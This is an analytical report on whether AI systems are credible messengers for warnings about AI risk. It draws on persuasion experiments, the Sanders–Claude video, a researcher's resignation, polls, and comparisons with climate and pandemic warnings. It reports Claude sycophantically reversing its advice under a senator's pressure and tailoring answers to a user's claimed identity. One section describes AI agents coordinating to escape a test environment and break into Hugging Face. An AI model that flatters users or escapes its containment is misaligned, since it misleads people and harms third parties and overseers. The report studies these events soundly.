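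Before the conversation, one group saw no message about bias. A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third group read that the system's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth group read the same message as the third, along with true statements about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. This group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

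On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw no message, 0.93 in the group that read about training data and 0.86 in the group that also read about Altman. The two partisan messages reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%). Of the people who saw no message, 34.4% completely gave up the misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one. The general message about bias made no detectable difference.

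People who had read the strongest message wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. They also became less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. So if an official relies on an AI system's warning, opponents could attack her for consulting it at all.

The second study put more emphasis on motives. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), released in September 2026 before peer review, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. They then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on housing policy in one experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the other.

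The message reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). That figure is an average of percentages. On a 100-point scale, the message reduced the change by 2.06 points, while people who had not read it moved by an average of 8.42. This suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, although the 8.42 average is very uncertain and varied a good deal between topics. In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The message did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

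The results suggest that people react more to a suspected motive or a hostile allegiance than to learning that a system is imperfect. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general message described a bias that developers were trying to correct, and had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's message was just as general about politics, but it mentioned motives and manipulation. The two studies also differed in other ways, including their topics and chatbots, so this comparison is only suggestive. In the earlier British experiment that displayed a chatbot's instructions, persuasion similarly fell by about half.

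Neither study had the chatbot warn about AI or varied what it or its maker stood to gain from such a warning. A direct test would show everyone the same AI-written warning about AI, and tell some people that the AI's maker would gain from the recommended rules, others that it would lose, and the rest nothing about the maker's interests. Until someone runs that test, the figures above give only a rough discount. If suspicion cuts the weight of an AI system's warning by 28%, the lay estimate of 0.33 falls to 0.24, and a 48% cut lowers it to 0.17. The citizen would then move from 20% to about 30% with the smaller cut or 27% with the larger, compared with 36% after a warning from a human expert not suspected of self-interest.

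Whether a warning deserves this discount depends on the case. In the economics experiment, ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most specialists hold, so the messages about bias probably made people less accurate. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot did have instructions to persuade, so the discount was reasonable. A general suspicion of AI motives will reduce the effect of true warnings as well as false ones. Orchinik and Rand call for research on messages that would help people tell the two apart.

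The discount may also shrink with time, which both studies could have missed because they measured opinions soon after the conversation. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the idea that people at first discount a message because they suspect the speaker's motives, but later remember the message better than its source. Someone who dismissed an AI system's warning as hype might take the danger more seriously a month later, but that would be too late if the warning called for action within days.

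### Which way the interest runs

All this assumes that listeners know what the sender stands to gain or lose, which they usually don't when the sender is an AI system. If the minister believes AI could take over the running of the health service, she might buy less AI, which would hurt the company that made the system. Or she might buy only from the company that seems most careful, which could well be the one whose system warned her. The same warning could attract investors this year and bring strict regulation five years from now. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these effects the company expects to be larger.

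The company can also train its system to stress the dangers of AI, play them down or describe both sides, and outsiders rarely see those decisions in full. The minister therefore can't tell whether the warning reflects the evidence, a deliberate choice by the company or an accident of training.

It is even harder to say what the system itself would lose. A human employee who warns about her own company may lose her job, an obvious loss. An AI system has no salary or career, and it is an open question whether present systems have lasting aims or whether restriction would be a loss to them. Asking the system doesn't settle this, because its answer comes from the same training as its warning. Signs of reluctance are ambiguous too. A company that knows people believe reluctant speakers could train its system to sound reluctant, and a system with its own aims might accept a small restriction now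 to gain more trust later.

A listener who doesn't know whether a sender gains or loses by warning should treat the warning itself as evidence that it gains. Suppose the minister initially thinks the system is equally likely to be either of those two senders in the table. The one that gains would warn in 63% of all cases and the one that loses in about 4%, so a warning is much more likely to have come from the one that gains. By Bayes' rule, her estimate after the warning should be only 18%, well below the 46% she would get by averaging the table's 14% and 77%. To give the warning as much weight as one from a sender with no stake, she would have to be about 95% sure beforehand that the system loses by warning. She is unlikely to be that sure about an AI system unless someone independent of the company can examine how the company trained it.

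## Comparing an AI system's warning about AI with insiders' warnings in 2026

No experiment has compared an AI system's warning about AI with the same warning from someone who builds AI, but in 2026 Americans heard something like both. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders released a video in which the chatbot Claude told him that AI companies' use of personal data threatened privacy and democracy. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The response to Coxon was much larger, but this may not be because he was a human insider, since the two cases also differed in many other ways.

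### Senator Sanders questions Claude

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who wants much stricter control of AI companies, published the nine-minute video on 19 March 2026. According to IBTimes UK, he asked how AI companies collect personal data, and Claude said that they gather people's browsing history, location and purchases and combine them into detailed profiles, mostly without meaningful consent. Claude also said that political campaigns can use such profiles to find voters with particular weaknesses, such as money worries or distrust of institutions, and send each group a different message, and that this undermines democracy.

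Sanders then asked about a moratorium on new AI data centres, which he already supported. Claude called it a difficult question and suggested that strict rules on collecting and using data might work better than a pause. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such rules. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* quotes the reply: "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality." Claude then called a moratorium "a pragmatic response".

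Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, considers this a plain case of sycophancy and calls Claude "a mirror, not a source". He interviewed Claude himself after telling it that he wanted to show how silly the senator's interview was. Claude criticised the video, and Masnick advises readers to trust neither conversation. He also thinks Claude got the substance wrong. Data brokers and advertising companies do most of the tracking it described, while Anthropic charges people to use its models and doesn't build advertising profiles. A law based on the video could regulate the wrong businesses.

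Sanders had given Claude a reason to change its mind, so the change alone doesn't prove sycophancy. If lobbyists will block the better policy, the second-best one looks more attractive, and a sensible human adviser might also have changed her advice. Cora7, a blog post that Claude drafted and a human reviewed, describes an attempt to repeat the exchange. Two versions of Claude were each given the transcript three times, up to the senator's objection. All six replies moved towards a moratorium, though none used the word "naive". With six trials, the true rate could be as low as about 60%. A better test would also push Claude in the opposite direction, for example by arguing that a moratorium would only move the data centres abroad, and see whether it changed its advice just as easily.

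A second informal test varied the user's stated identity. Gizmodo reported that Claude admits to collecting huge amounts of data if the user claims to be Sanders, but plays this down if the user claims to be Donald Trump. The article relies on an X post by Will Manidis, the founder of an AI company. In his example, Claude told the user posing as Trump that its own data collection was mostly harmless and that the real issue was Clearview, a facial recognition company. One post can't establish how regularly this happens. If it is regular, an official can learn only from the parts of an answer that Claude would also have given to someone with opposite views.

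By that standard, Claude's first answer about the moratorium was the most informative part of the video. A system that simply agreed with Sanders would have backed the moratorium at once, but Claude favoured a different policy until he pressed it. But pausing data centre construction would probably cost Anthropic more than new rules on data would, so a suspicious viewer could attribute the first answer to the company's interests and the second to the senator's.

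The video had over two million views within days. The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI* reports that some viewers found it effective, while others, including people on the left, made fun of it. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz was reminded of a joke about typing "I'm evil" into a document and getting scared. On the right, RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) mocked Sanders for treating a chatbot's answers like "sworn testimony". Gizmodo was kinder, pointing out that Claude was confirming what many people already knew, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, might one day have to explain to Congress why his own product had said it.

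Most of the mockery was about the decision to ask a chatbot, and little of it addressed whether companies collect the data. This fits the criticism that an AI system only repeats what people have already written. None of the coverage measured whether the video changed anyone's mind.

### What Coxon claimed and what he gave up

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his claim that neither company "is acting responsibly" and that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He later told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise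 it.

Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than any human). Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

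Coxon claimed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and that this belief is right. His colleagues' support is much better evidence for the first claim. They know what people at Anthropic believe, but not whether the belief is right, because nobody has built the systems in question. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, similarly accepts that many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid but describes their percentages as guesswork.

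The best evidence of Coxon's sincerity is that he gave up his equity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left after four. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". She contrasted him with researchers who had left other companies after years and presumably kept their shares.

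Other outlets took this as a sign that he meant what he said. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argued that a warning is harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to make it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* said the timing underscored how serious his concerns were.

The sacrifice is less clear-cut than these accounts suggest. Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, which could lose value if his warning leads to strict regulation or gain value if it convinces investors that AI is extremely powerful. Big Technology adds that critics of AI companies can build good careers from podcasts, books and jobs with campaign groups. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His warning was therefore a prediction about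 where competition would lead, not a report of specific wrongdoing that an investigator could check.

Some listeners still doubted Coxon's independence. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Giving up shares answers the accusation that he wanted to make money, but not the accusation that he had a political aim.

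Listeners should also allow for how many people could have given such a warning. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of resigning in alarm in a given year if the danger isn't real and five times that chance if it is. At least one would then resign in alarm in 63% of years without the danger and in over 99% of years with it. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, which would raise a minister's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 10% to 15%. If she had picked one researcher in advance and that person had resigned in alarm, the ratio would be 5 and her estimate would rise to 36%. These figures are invented, but any large industry has the same problem. The support from Hubinger and Marks helps somewhat, although they too chose to speak up. A confidential survey of every researcher would be much better evidence than a few public statements.

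### The response in Congress

Members of Congress reacted within a day. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, described the reaction as broader than after earlier safety warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it drew in lawmakers who are rarely forceful in debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. Cruz, whose committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, appeared on television to discuss a bill on catastrophic risks, but he also shared the posts questioning Coxon's independence.

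Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress who called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Sanders said he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He had questioned Claude on his own six months earlier, and now he was inviting other lawmakers to a private briefing on the risks of AI.

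Congress was still far from acting on these calls. Solender found little urgency among congressional leaders and described Congress as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The House had only four more working days before the November elections, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. The Wall Street Journal also reported little sign that Congress would pass its first law overseeing AI models. Some of the activity had begun before Coxon spoke. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while".

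The warning also put some lawmakers off. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a new committee on AI, partly because its members could learn about the subject. Whether officials believe a warning therefore does not always determine whether they support a response to it.

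### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspected AI companies of using warnings as marketing, so Coxon told readers that his was "not a marketing stunt." Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), published three days before the Sanders video, gives the usual reasoning behind this suspicion. If AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few careful companies can build it safely, which is an attractive message for their investors. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told a panel that companies issued the warnings partly to raise money and partly to justify their own existence.

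Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, extended the argument to Coxon. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he suggests that a technology able to wipe out civilisation sounds more than capable of handling work email. He grants that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends this. As evidence, he cites a March 2023 open letter that used similar language to call for a pause in AI development, after which companies attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

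Big Technology replies that if the warnings were marketing, they were terrible marketing. Politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses, at a time when both companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. Public opinion supports this reply. Axios cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several heads of AI companies privately feared a movement to ban AI by 2028.

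Both sides may be right, since they are thinking of different audiences. A warning can put off voters and customers while attracting investors who want a share of something powerful. It is still unclear how much the September warnings hurt the companies. A month after Coxon resigned, Serazio could still describe OpenAI and Anthropic as considering trillion-dollar share sales.

A listener has reason to doubt the warning if the hope of sales caused it. If Coxon would have said the same thing anyway, he is no less believable because it helped Anthropic's sales. Serazio's version of the charge, in which intentions don't matter, therefore leaves the warning as credible as before. The stronger version, in which companies exaggerate to raise money, is a good reason to discount warnings from the heads of companies that are about to sell shares, but a weaker reason to discount a warning from someone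 who has just given up his shares.

### Whether the public believed the warnings

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico of 2,064 American adults, taken on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. About half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% thought such statements were marketing. The question was about industry leaders in general, so it may understate how many people believed Coxon.

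People can accept that someone is sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Yet 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a fear these leaders have expressed themselves. Low trust may even increase the fear, because a danger seems worse when the people in charge of it seem unreliable.

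Working in AI research may not bring much trust. A 2025 survey in *PNAS Nexus* found that Americans rate AI scientists below climate scientists. The choice of messenger might also matter less than campaigners expect. In a survey experiment about AI's effect on the environment, it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. But neither result compares a person with an AI system. A chatbot designed to persuade people of the risk from AI provides closer evidence, but its users chose to talk to it, and there was only a weak measure of whether they changed their minds.

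Most Americans who feared AI in September had probably feared it before. These polls asked different questions, so their figures can't be read as a trend.

| Date of poll | Who was asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct |
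| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) discusses the YouGov survey in the first row, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the poll in the second. No event in those months would explain a fall from 53% to 27%, so the gap illustrates how much the wording and the sample can matter. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards. This poll deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for limits on AI, but its result is in line with the others.

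Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, little changed from March, even though the Coxon affair and several alarming incidents had happened in between. This suggests that the warnings changed fewer minds than the excitement in Congress might imply. It doesn't prove that they had no effect, because people's views on extinction could have changed while their views on daily life did not.

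Persuading voters to prioritize the risk from AI seems to be harder than persuading them that it exists. In the poll Jain presented, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct but still left it out of their top two. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people must therefore have been using a technology they thought likely to destroy humanity.

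By late September, polls showed plenty of support for regulating or slowing AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In early October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held that view. None of these polls asked people what they would give up to get a slowdown.

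### Why the two episodes are hard to compare

The health minister from the earlier sections couldn't use these two episodes to decide whether to announce her concerns about AI through Claude or through a former employee of an AI company, because too much else changed between March and September.

| | Claude in March | Coxon in September |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Loss of privacy and political manipulation | Human extinction |
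| How the warning came about | A senator asked questions | Coxon resigned and spoke out |
| Known cost to the speaker | None | Unvested shares in Anthropic |
| Views | Over 2 million | Over 115 million |
| Response in Congress | Sanders continued to press for a moratorium | Dozens of members called for action |

The difference in subject alone might explain the response. Claude repeated familiar complaints about personal data, while Coxon said that everyone might die within a few years. Sanders also prompted Claude's warning. He chose the subject, asked the questions and argued with an answer he didn't like, so viewers could reasonably have judged the video as a message from a politician. Coxon's posts came two months before an election, when politicians have more reason to respond to whatever voters are discussing. The audience figures may not be comparable either, since X counts a view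 when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it.

Claude and Coxon warned about different things, so the effect of the speaker remains unknown. If Claude had told Sanders in March that AI would probably kill everyone by 2030, newspapers would surely have covered it more widely than a conversation about advertising profiles, but many people would have dismissed it as science fiction that the model had learned from its training text. If Coxon had resigned over data collection, Congress might hardly have noticed.

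### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important event between the two warnings came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Hundreds of them worked together to get out of their testing environment and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They were apparently pursuing a goal in the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

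Some of the response in Congress was plainly about the break-in. In the week Coxon resigned, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating it, and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate. Several other lawmakers had sent OpenAI similar requests in the weeks before Coxon said anything. OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules also came after the incidents. Coxon described events like the break-in as "warning shots".

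This could explain why his warning got a broader response than those of earlier staff. His listeners had already read about an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, which earlier listeners had to imagine. People also have fewer reasons to doubt an incident than a warning. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked without having to trust OpenAI, Coxon or a chatbot. It is hard to see the break-in as an advertisement, since it led to investigations and exposed a failure of control at the company responsible.

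But the break-in didn't produce the same burst of proposals when it became public in July. The burst came nearly two months later, in the days after Coxon's posts. One plausible explanation is that the break-in and the posts made each other more persuasive. The break-in was a sign of danger, and Coxon told people what he thought it meant and what might follow. Many politicians might have treated the break-in as only a computer security problem if he hadn't spoken up, and more of them might have dismissed him as another worried researcher if it hadn't happened.

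None of the polls described above was taken in the weeks between the break-in and the resignation, so they can't separate the two effects. But they give some reason to doubt that the break-in dominated public opinion. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves.

The break-in is also strong evidence for a narrower conclusion than Coxon's, namely that current agents can coordinate, get past their safeguards and attack systems that nobody asked them to attack. Extinction would require far more capable systems, and Hubinger himself considers the risk from present models low. The break-in therefore gives officials good reason to demand better safeguards for AI agents now, even if they think Coxon's prediction is far too pessimistic.

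## Checking whether the messenger was what failed on climate and pandemics

A quarter of American voters expect AI to make humanity extinct but leave it out of their top two issues. A more believable messenger wouldn't help with these voters, because they already believe the warning. The record is longer for climate change and pandemics, which scientists have warned about for decades. People who ignored the scientists would have listened to an AI system only if disbelief was what stopped them from acting.

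### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Suppose a scientific body warns 100 health ministers that a pandemic is coming. Of these, 90% hear the warning, 70% of those who hear it believe it, 30% of the believers put it ahead of their other business, and 30% of that group spend money on precautions. The share who act is the product of the four:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.057

About six ministers in 100 act. The table shows how that changes when some of the shares improve.

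| Change | Share of ministers who act |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 7.3% |
| Everyone who hears the warning believes it | 8.1% |
| Priority doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 | 11.3% |
| Priority and action both double | 22.7% |

Even a messenger whom every minister believed would get only eight of them to act. Belief has little room to rise because 70% already believe the scientists. If only 20% had believed them, a messenger who raised belief to 90% would multiply the number who act by 4.5. The value of a new messenger therefore depends mostly on how many people believe the old one.

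These figures are illustrative, and in practice the four shares are not independent. The ministers who doubt a warning may be the ones with the most to lose by heeding it. If the newly persuaded were half as likely as the others to give it priority, raising belief to 0.9 would lift the share who act to only 6.5%. But a messenger who makes the danger vivid might lead more ministers both to believe the warning and to give it priority. Averages can also mislead when a group decides together. If a bill is two votes short and two members oppose it because they doubt the science, persuading them would pass the bill.

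An official can check whether the messenger was what failed for a particular warning by looking at what the people who already believe it have done. If most of them have done nothing, a more persuasive messenger will mainly add believers who don't act either.

### How many people distrust scientists

News outlets do not seem to have softened the warnings about climate change. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from ten major American and British outlets and the six assessment reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. The outlets' claims tended to shift towards the more severe end of their source while staying within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets showed similar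 patterns. These results do not show how many people read the articles.

Most people also trust the scientists. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People were surer of scientists' ability than of their character. While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Only 19% objected to scientists communicating their findings to politicians.

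However, an average of 3.62 is moderate. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites a 2018 finding that only 18% of the world's population reported high trust in scientists. Both findings can be true if most people trust scientists somewhat and few trust them a great deal. The 2025 survey also ran online, so it overrepresented educated people in poorer countries. And people who trust scientists in general may still not believe a particular warning, especially an unwelcome one.

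Pew Research Center reported in January 2026 that 77% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. *The surprising truth about trust in science* gives Pew's earlier figures as 87% in 2020 and 73% in 2023, so confidence fell during the pandemic and has recovered only a little. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with some or a great deal of confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% for 50 years, although the share with a great deal dropped sharply in 2022.

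If trust is a fair guide to belief, the example's 0.7 is about right for the public as a whole, and a new messenger could increase action by at most about 40%.

### Where the messenger does matter

The parties differ widely around that average. According to Pew Research Center, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. In *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found that overall trust had stayed high and stable for half a century while the parties moved apart. They also found that 50 years ago, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did.

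In most of the countries they studied, Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between political orientation and trust in scientists. In some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. They suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may explain the pattern better than voters' own ideology. If so, the messenger American conservatives lack may be a conservative leader, and an AI system would be a poor substitute.

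Belief could rise further among Republicans. Replacing 0.7 with 0.65 in the example gives 5.3% who act, and closing the gap with Democrats would raise that to 7.3%. The gain in individual action is still small, but closing the gap could matter more for legislation, which a determined minority can block. Cologna and colleagues cite a simulation in which a minority that resists evidence delays the public's agreement with scientists on climate change.

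One obvious remedy is a messenger from the audience's own party. As an earlier section described, listeners think a speaker is less biased when he takes a position they did not expect, as a Republican might by warning about the climate. Evidence from AI conversations points weakly the other way. Czarnek and colleagues, in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, had a language model discuss people's doubts about climate change with them. The model seldom cited sources from the person's own group, and when it did, beliefs changed less. But it may have cited such sources only when it was already failing to persuade, and reading a chatbot's mention of a Republican is very different from hearing a Republican speak.

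Sceptics may also be easier to persuade than campaigners think, even without a special messenger. Penn Today describes a study that asked people to predict how persuasive climate articles would be, then tested the articles in a randomised experiment. The articles significantly increased sceptics' concern, although most people, and climate advocates especially, had expected them to have no effect.

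Turning that concern into action is harder. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* summarises an experiment that compared well-known climate messages among 13,000 Americans. The best of them stressed that scientists agree and prepared readers for false claims that they don't. The messages changed beliefs about the climate but did not increase donations to environmental causes.

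The doubts people describe in their own words show the same mixture. In the first version of their paper, Czarnek and colleagues reported on 1,947 people who had some reservation about climate change. The most common reservation, held by 15%, was that warming has natural causes. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic consequences of climate policies. A more trusted scientist might persuade the first group. The people who feel overwhelmed already think the problem is real, and those who worry about the economy may think so too.

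National figures loosely fit this pattern. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* that the share of Americans whom researchers class as "Alarmed" about the climate rose by 11 percentage points between 2014 and 2024. Emissions from American homes and businesses have stayed fairly level for 30 years, with no obvious fall as concern rose. Many things besides public opinion affect emissions, including population and the price of gas, so these figures don't test what alarm can do.

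### What AI conversations have done to climate views

The earliest large study of AI conversations about climate change used GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. In *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 3,290 people to discuss either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement with the model. The conversations took place between December 2021 and February 2022 and lasted between six and 12 rounds. The researchers did not instruct the model to persuade anyone, and they measured each person's attitudes to the topic before and after the conversation.

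*Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter* (Barncard, 2024) reports that the quarter of participants least convinced about climate change moved about 6% closer to the supportive end of the scale after talking with a chatbot. They also liked the chatbot least, rating it at least half a point lower on a five-point scale than the others did. So people can dislike a messenger and still move towards its view.

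The 6% is probably too high an estimate of the conversation's effect. Everyone in the study talked to the chatbot, so there was no comparison group. People chosen for an unusually low first score tend to score somewhat higher the second time anyway, because part of the low score was chance. Chen told Barncard that she would not say these people had come to accept human-caused climate change entirely. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the model is several generations old and the researchers did not measure behaviour.

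Czarnek and colleagues used a stronger design, randomly assigning people to discuss their own reservation with a language model, discuss something irrelevant with it, or read a standard message about the scientific consensus. The conversation about their reservation substantially reduced people's conviction in it, and the consensus message did not. Both had small effects on general attitudes to the climate. The conversation increased people's willingness to accept sacrifices more than the message did. It also increased donations to a climate charity, the only measure of behaviour in any of these conversation studies. Republicans changed too, though less than Democrats and independents. After a month, about 35% to 40% of the effect remained.

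An Australian team had less success with committed sceptics. In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, Hornsey and colleagues ran two experiments with ChatGPT, one with 949 people and one with 333. Both slightly increased people's intentions to help the environment, and the second also modestly increased support for climate policies. The effect on scepticism differed between the experiments, and extending the conversation from three rounds to six added nothing. Remshard and colleagues report that the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

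Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about the climate and split them into four groups. One group talked to a chatbot that was given figures on the emissions saved by various actions and told to tailor its suggestions to each person. Another talked to an ordinary chatbot, a third searched the web, and the last did nothing. The tailored chatbot was no better than a web search at teaching people which actions save the most emissions. But its users reported stronger intentions to take high-impact actions that were feasible for them, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the web search group. Their advantage over the group that did nothing was 0.18 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their advantage over the ordinary chatbot group was not significant.

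Better knowledge did not explain the stronger intentions. This gives some reason to hope that AI can help with the later steps, because it suggests that talking through what a particular person could do has some effect of its own. The same conversations did not increase support for climate policies, which averaged 85.8 among people who had used the tailored chatbot and 85.3 among those who had done nothing. Participants already supported the policies strongly, so there was little room for an increase.

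None of these experiments included a comparison group that had the same conversation with a climate scientist. The results may come from the patient, tailored replies, which a human with enough time could also give, rather than from the machine itself. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that AI avoids some of the hostility people feel towards a source they associate with the other side, but only a comparison with a human partner could test this. AI conversations about climate change have produced modest changes in belief, some change in intentions, one increase in donations, and very little change in support for policy.

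### Pandemic warnings before 2020

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that the world was not prepared for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic. The warning came about three months before the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, too late for much new preparation, but other experts had been giving governments similar warnings for years.

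Canada had dismantled its pandemic early warning system, as Radio Canada International's *The world is unfit to prevent another pandemic* (2021) reports. In the United States, scientists had long proposed a national centre for forecasting infectious diseases, modelled on the National Weather Service, but it was still unfunded when CBS News reported on the idea in *The computer algorithm that was among the first to detect the coronavirus*, in the spring of 2020. Dylan George, who had tracked biological threats for the Bush and Obama administrations, told CBS that everyone panics during an outbreak and forgets about it afterwards, which he called the panic-neglect cycle. If he is right, officials often believed in the danger but kept putting more immediate business first.

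### Who noticed the Wuhan outbreak first

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic comes closest to a direct test, because automated systems and human experts detected the same outbreak within hours of each other. Two of the automated systems, HealthMap and BlueDot, became well known. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and social media for signs of disease and publishes alerts. BlueDot, a company in Toronto, does similar work for paying clients. The main human-run alternative was the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED), a network of volunteer experts with an email list.

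| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019, about 7 p.m. | A ProMED editor began work on a report | Her colleagues |
| 30 December, 11:12 p.m. | HealthMap issued an alert | The public |
| 30 December, about half an hour later | ProMED published its report | 85,000 subscribers |
| 31 December, about 10 a.m. | BlueDot's system found a news article, and the company issued a warning within two hours | Paying clients |

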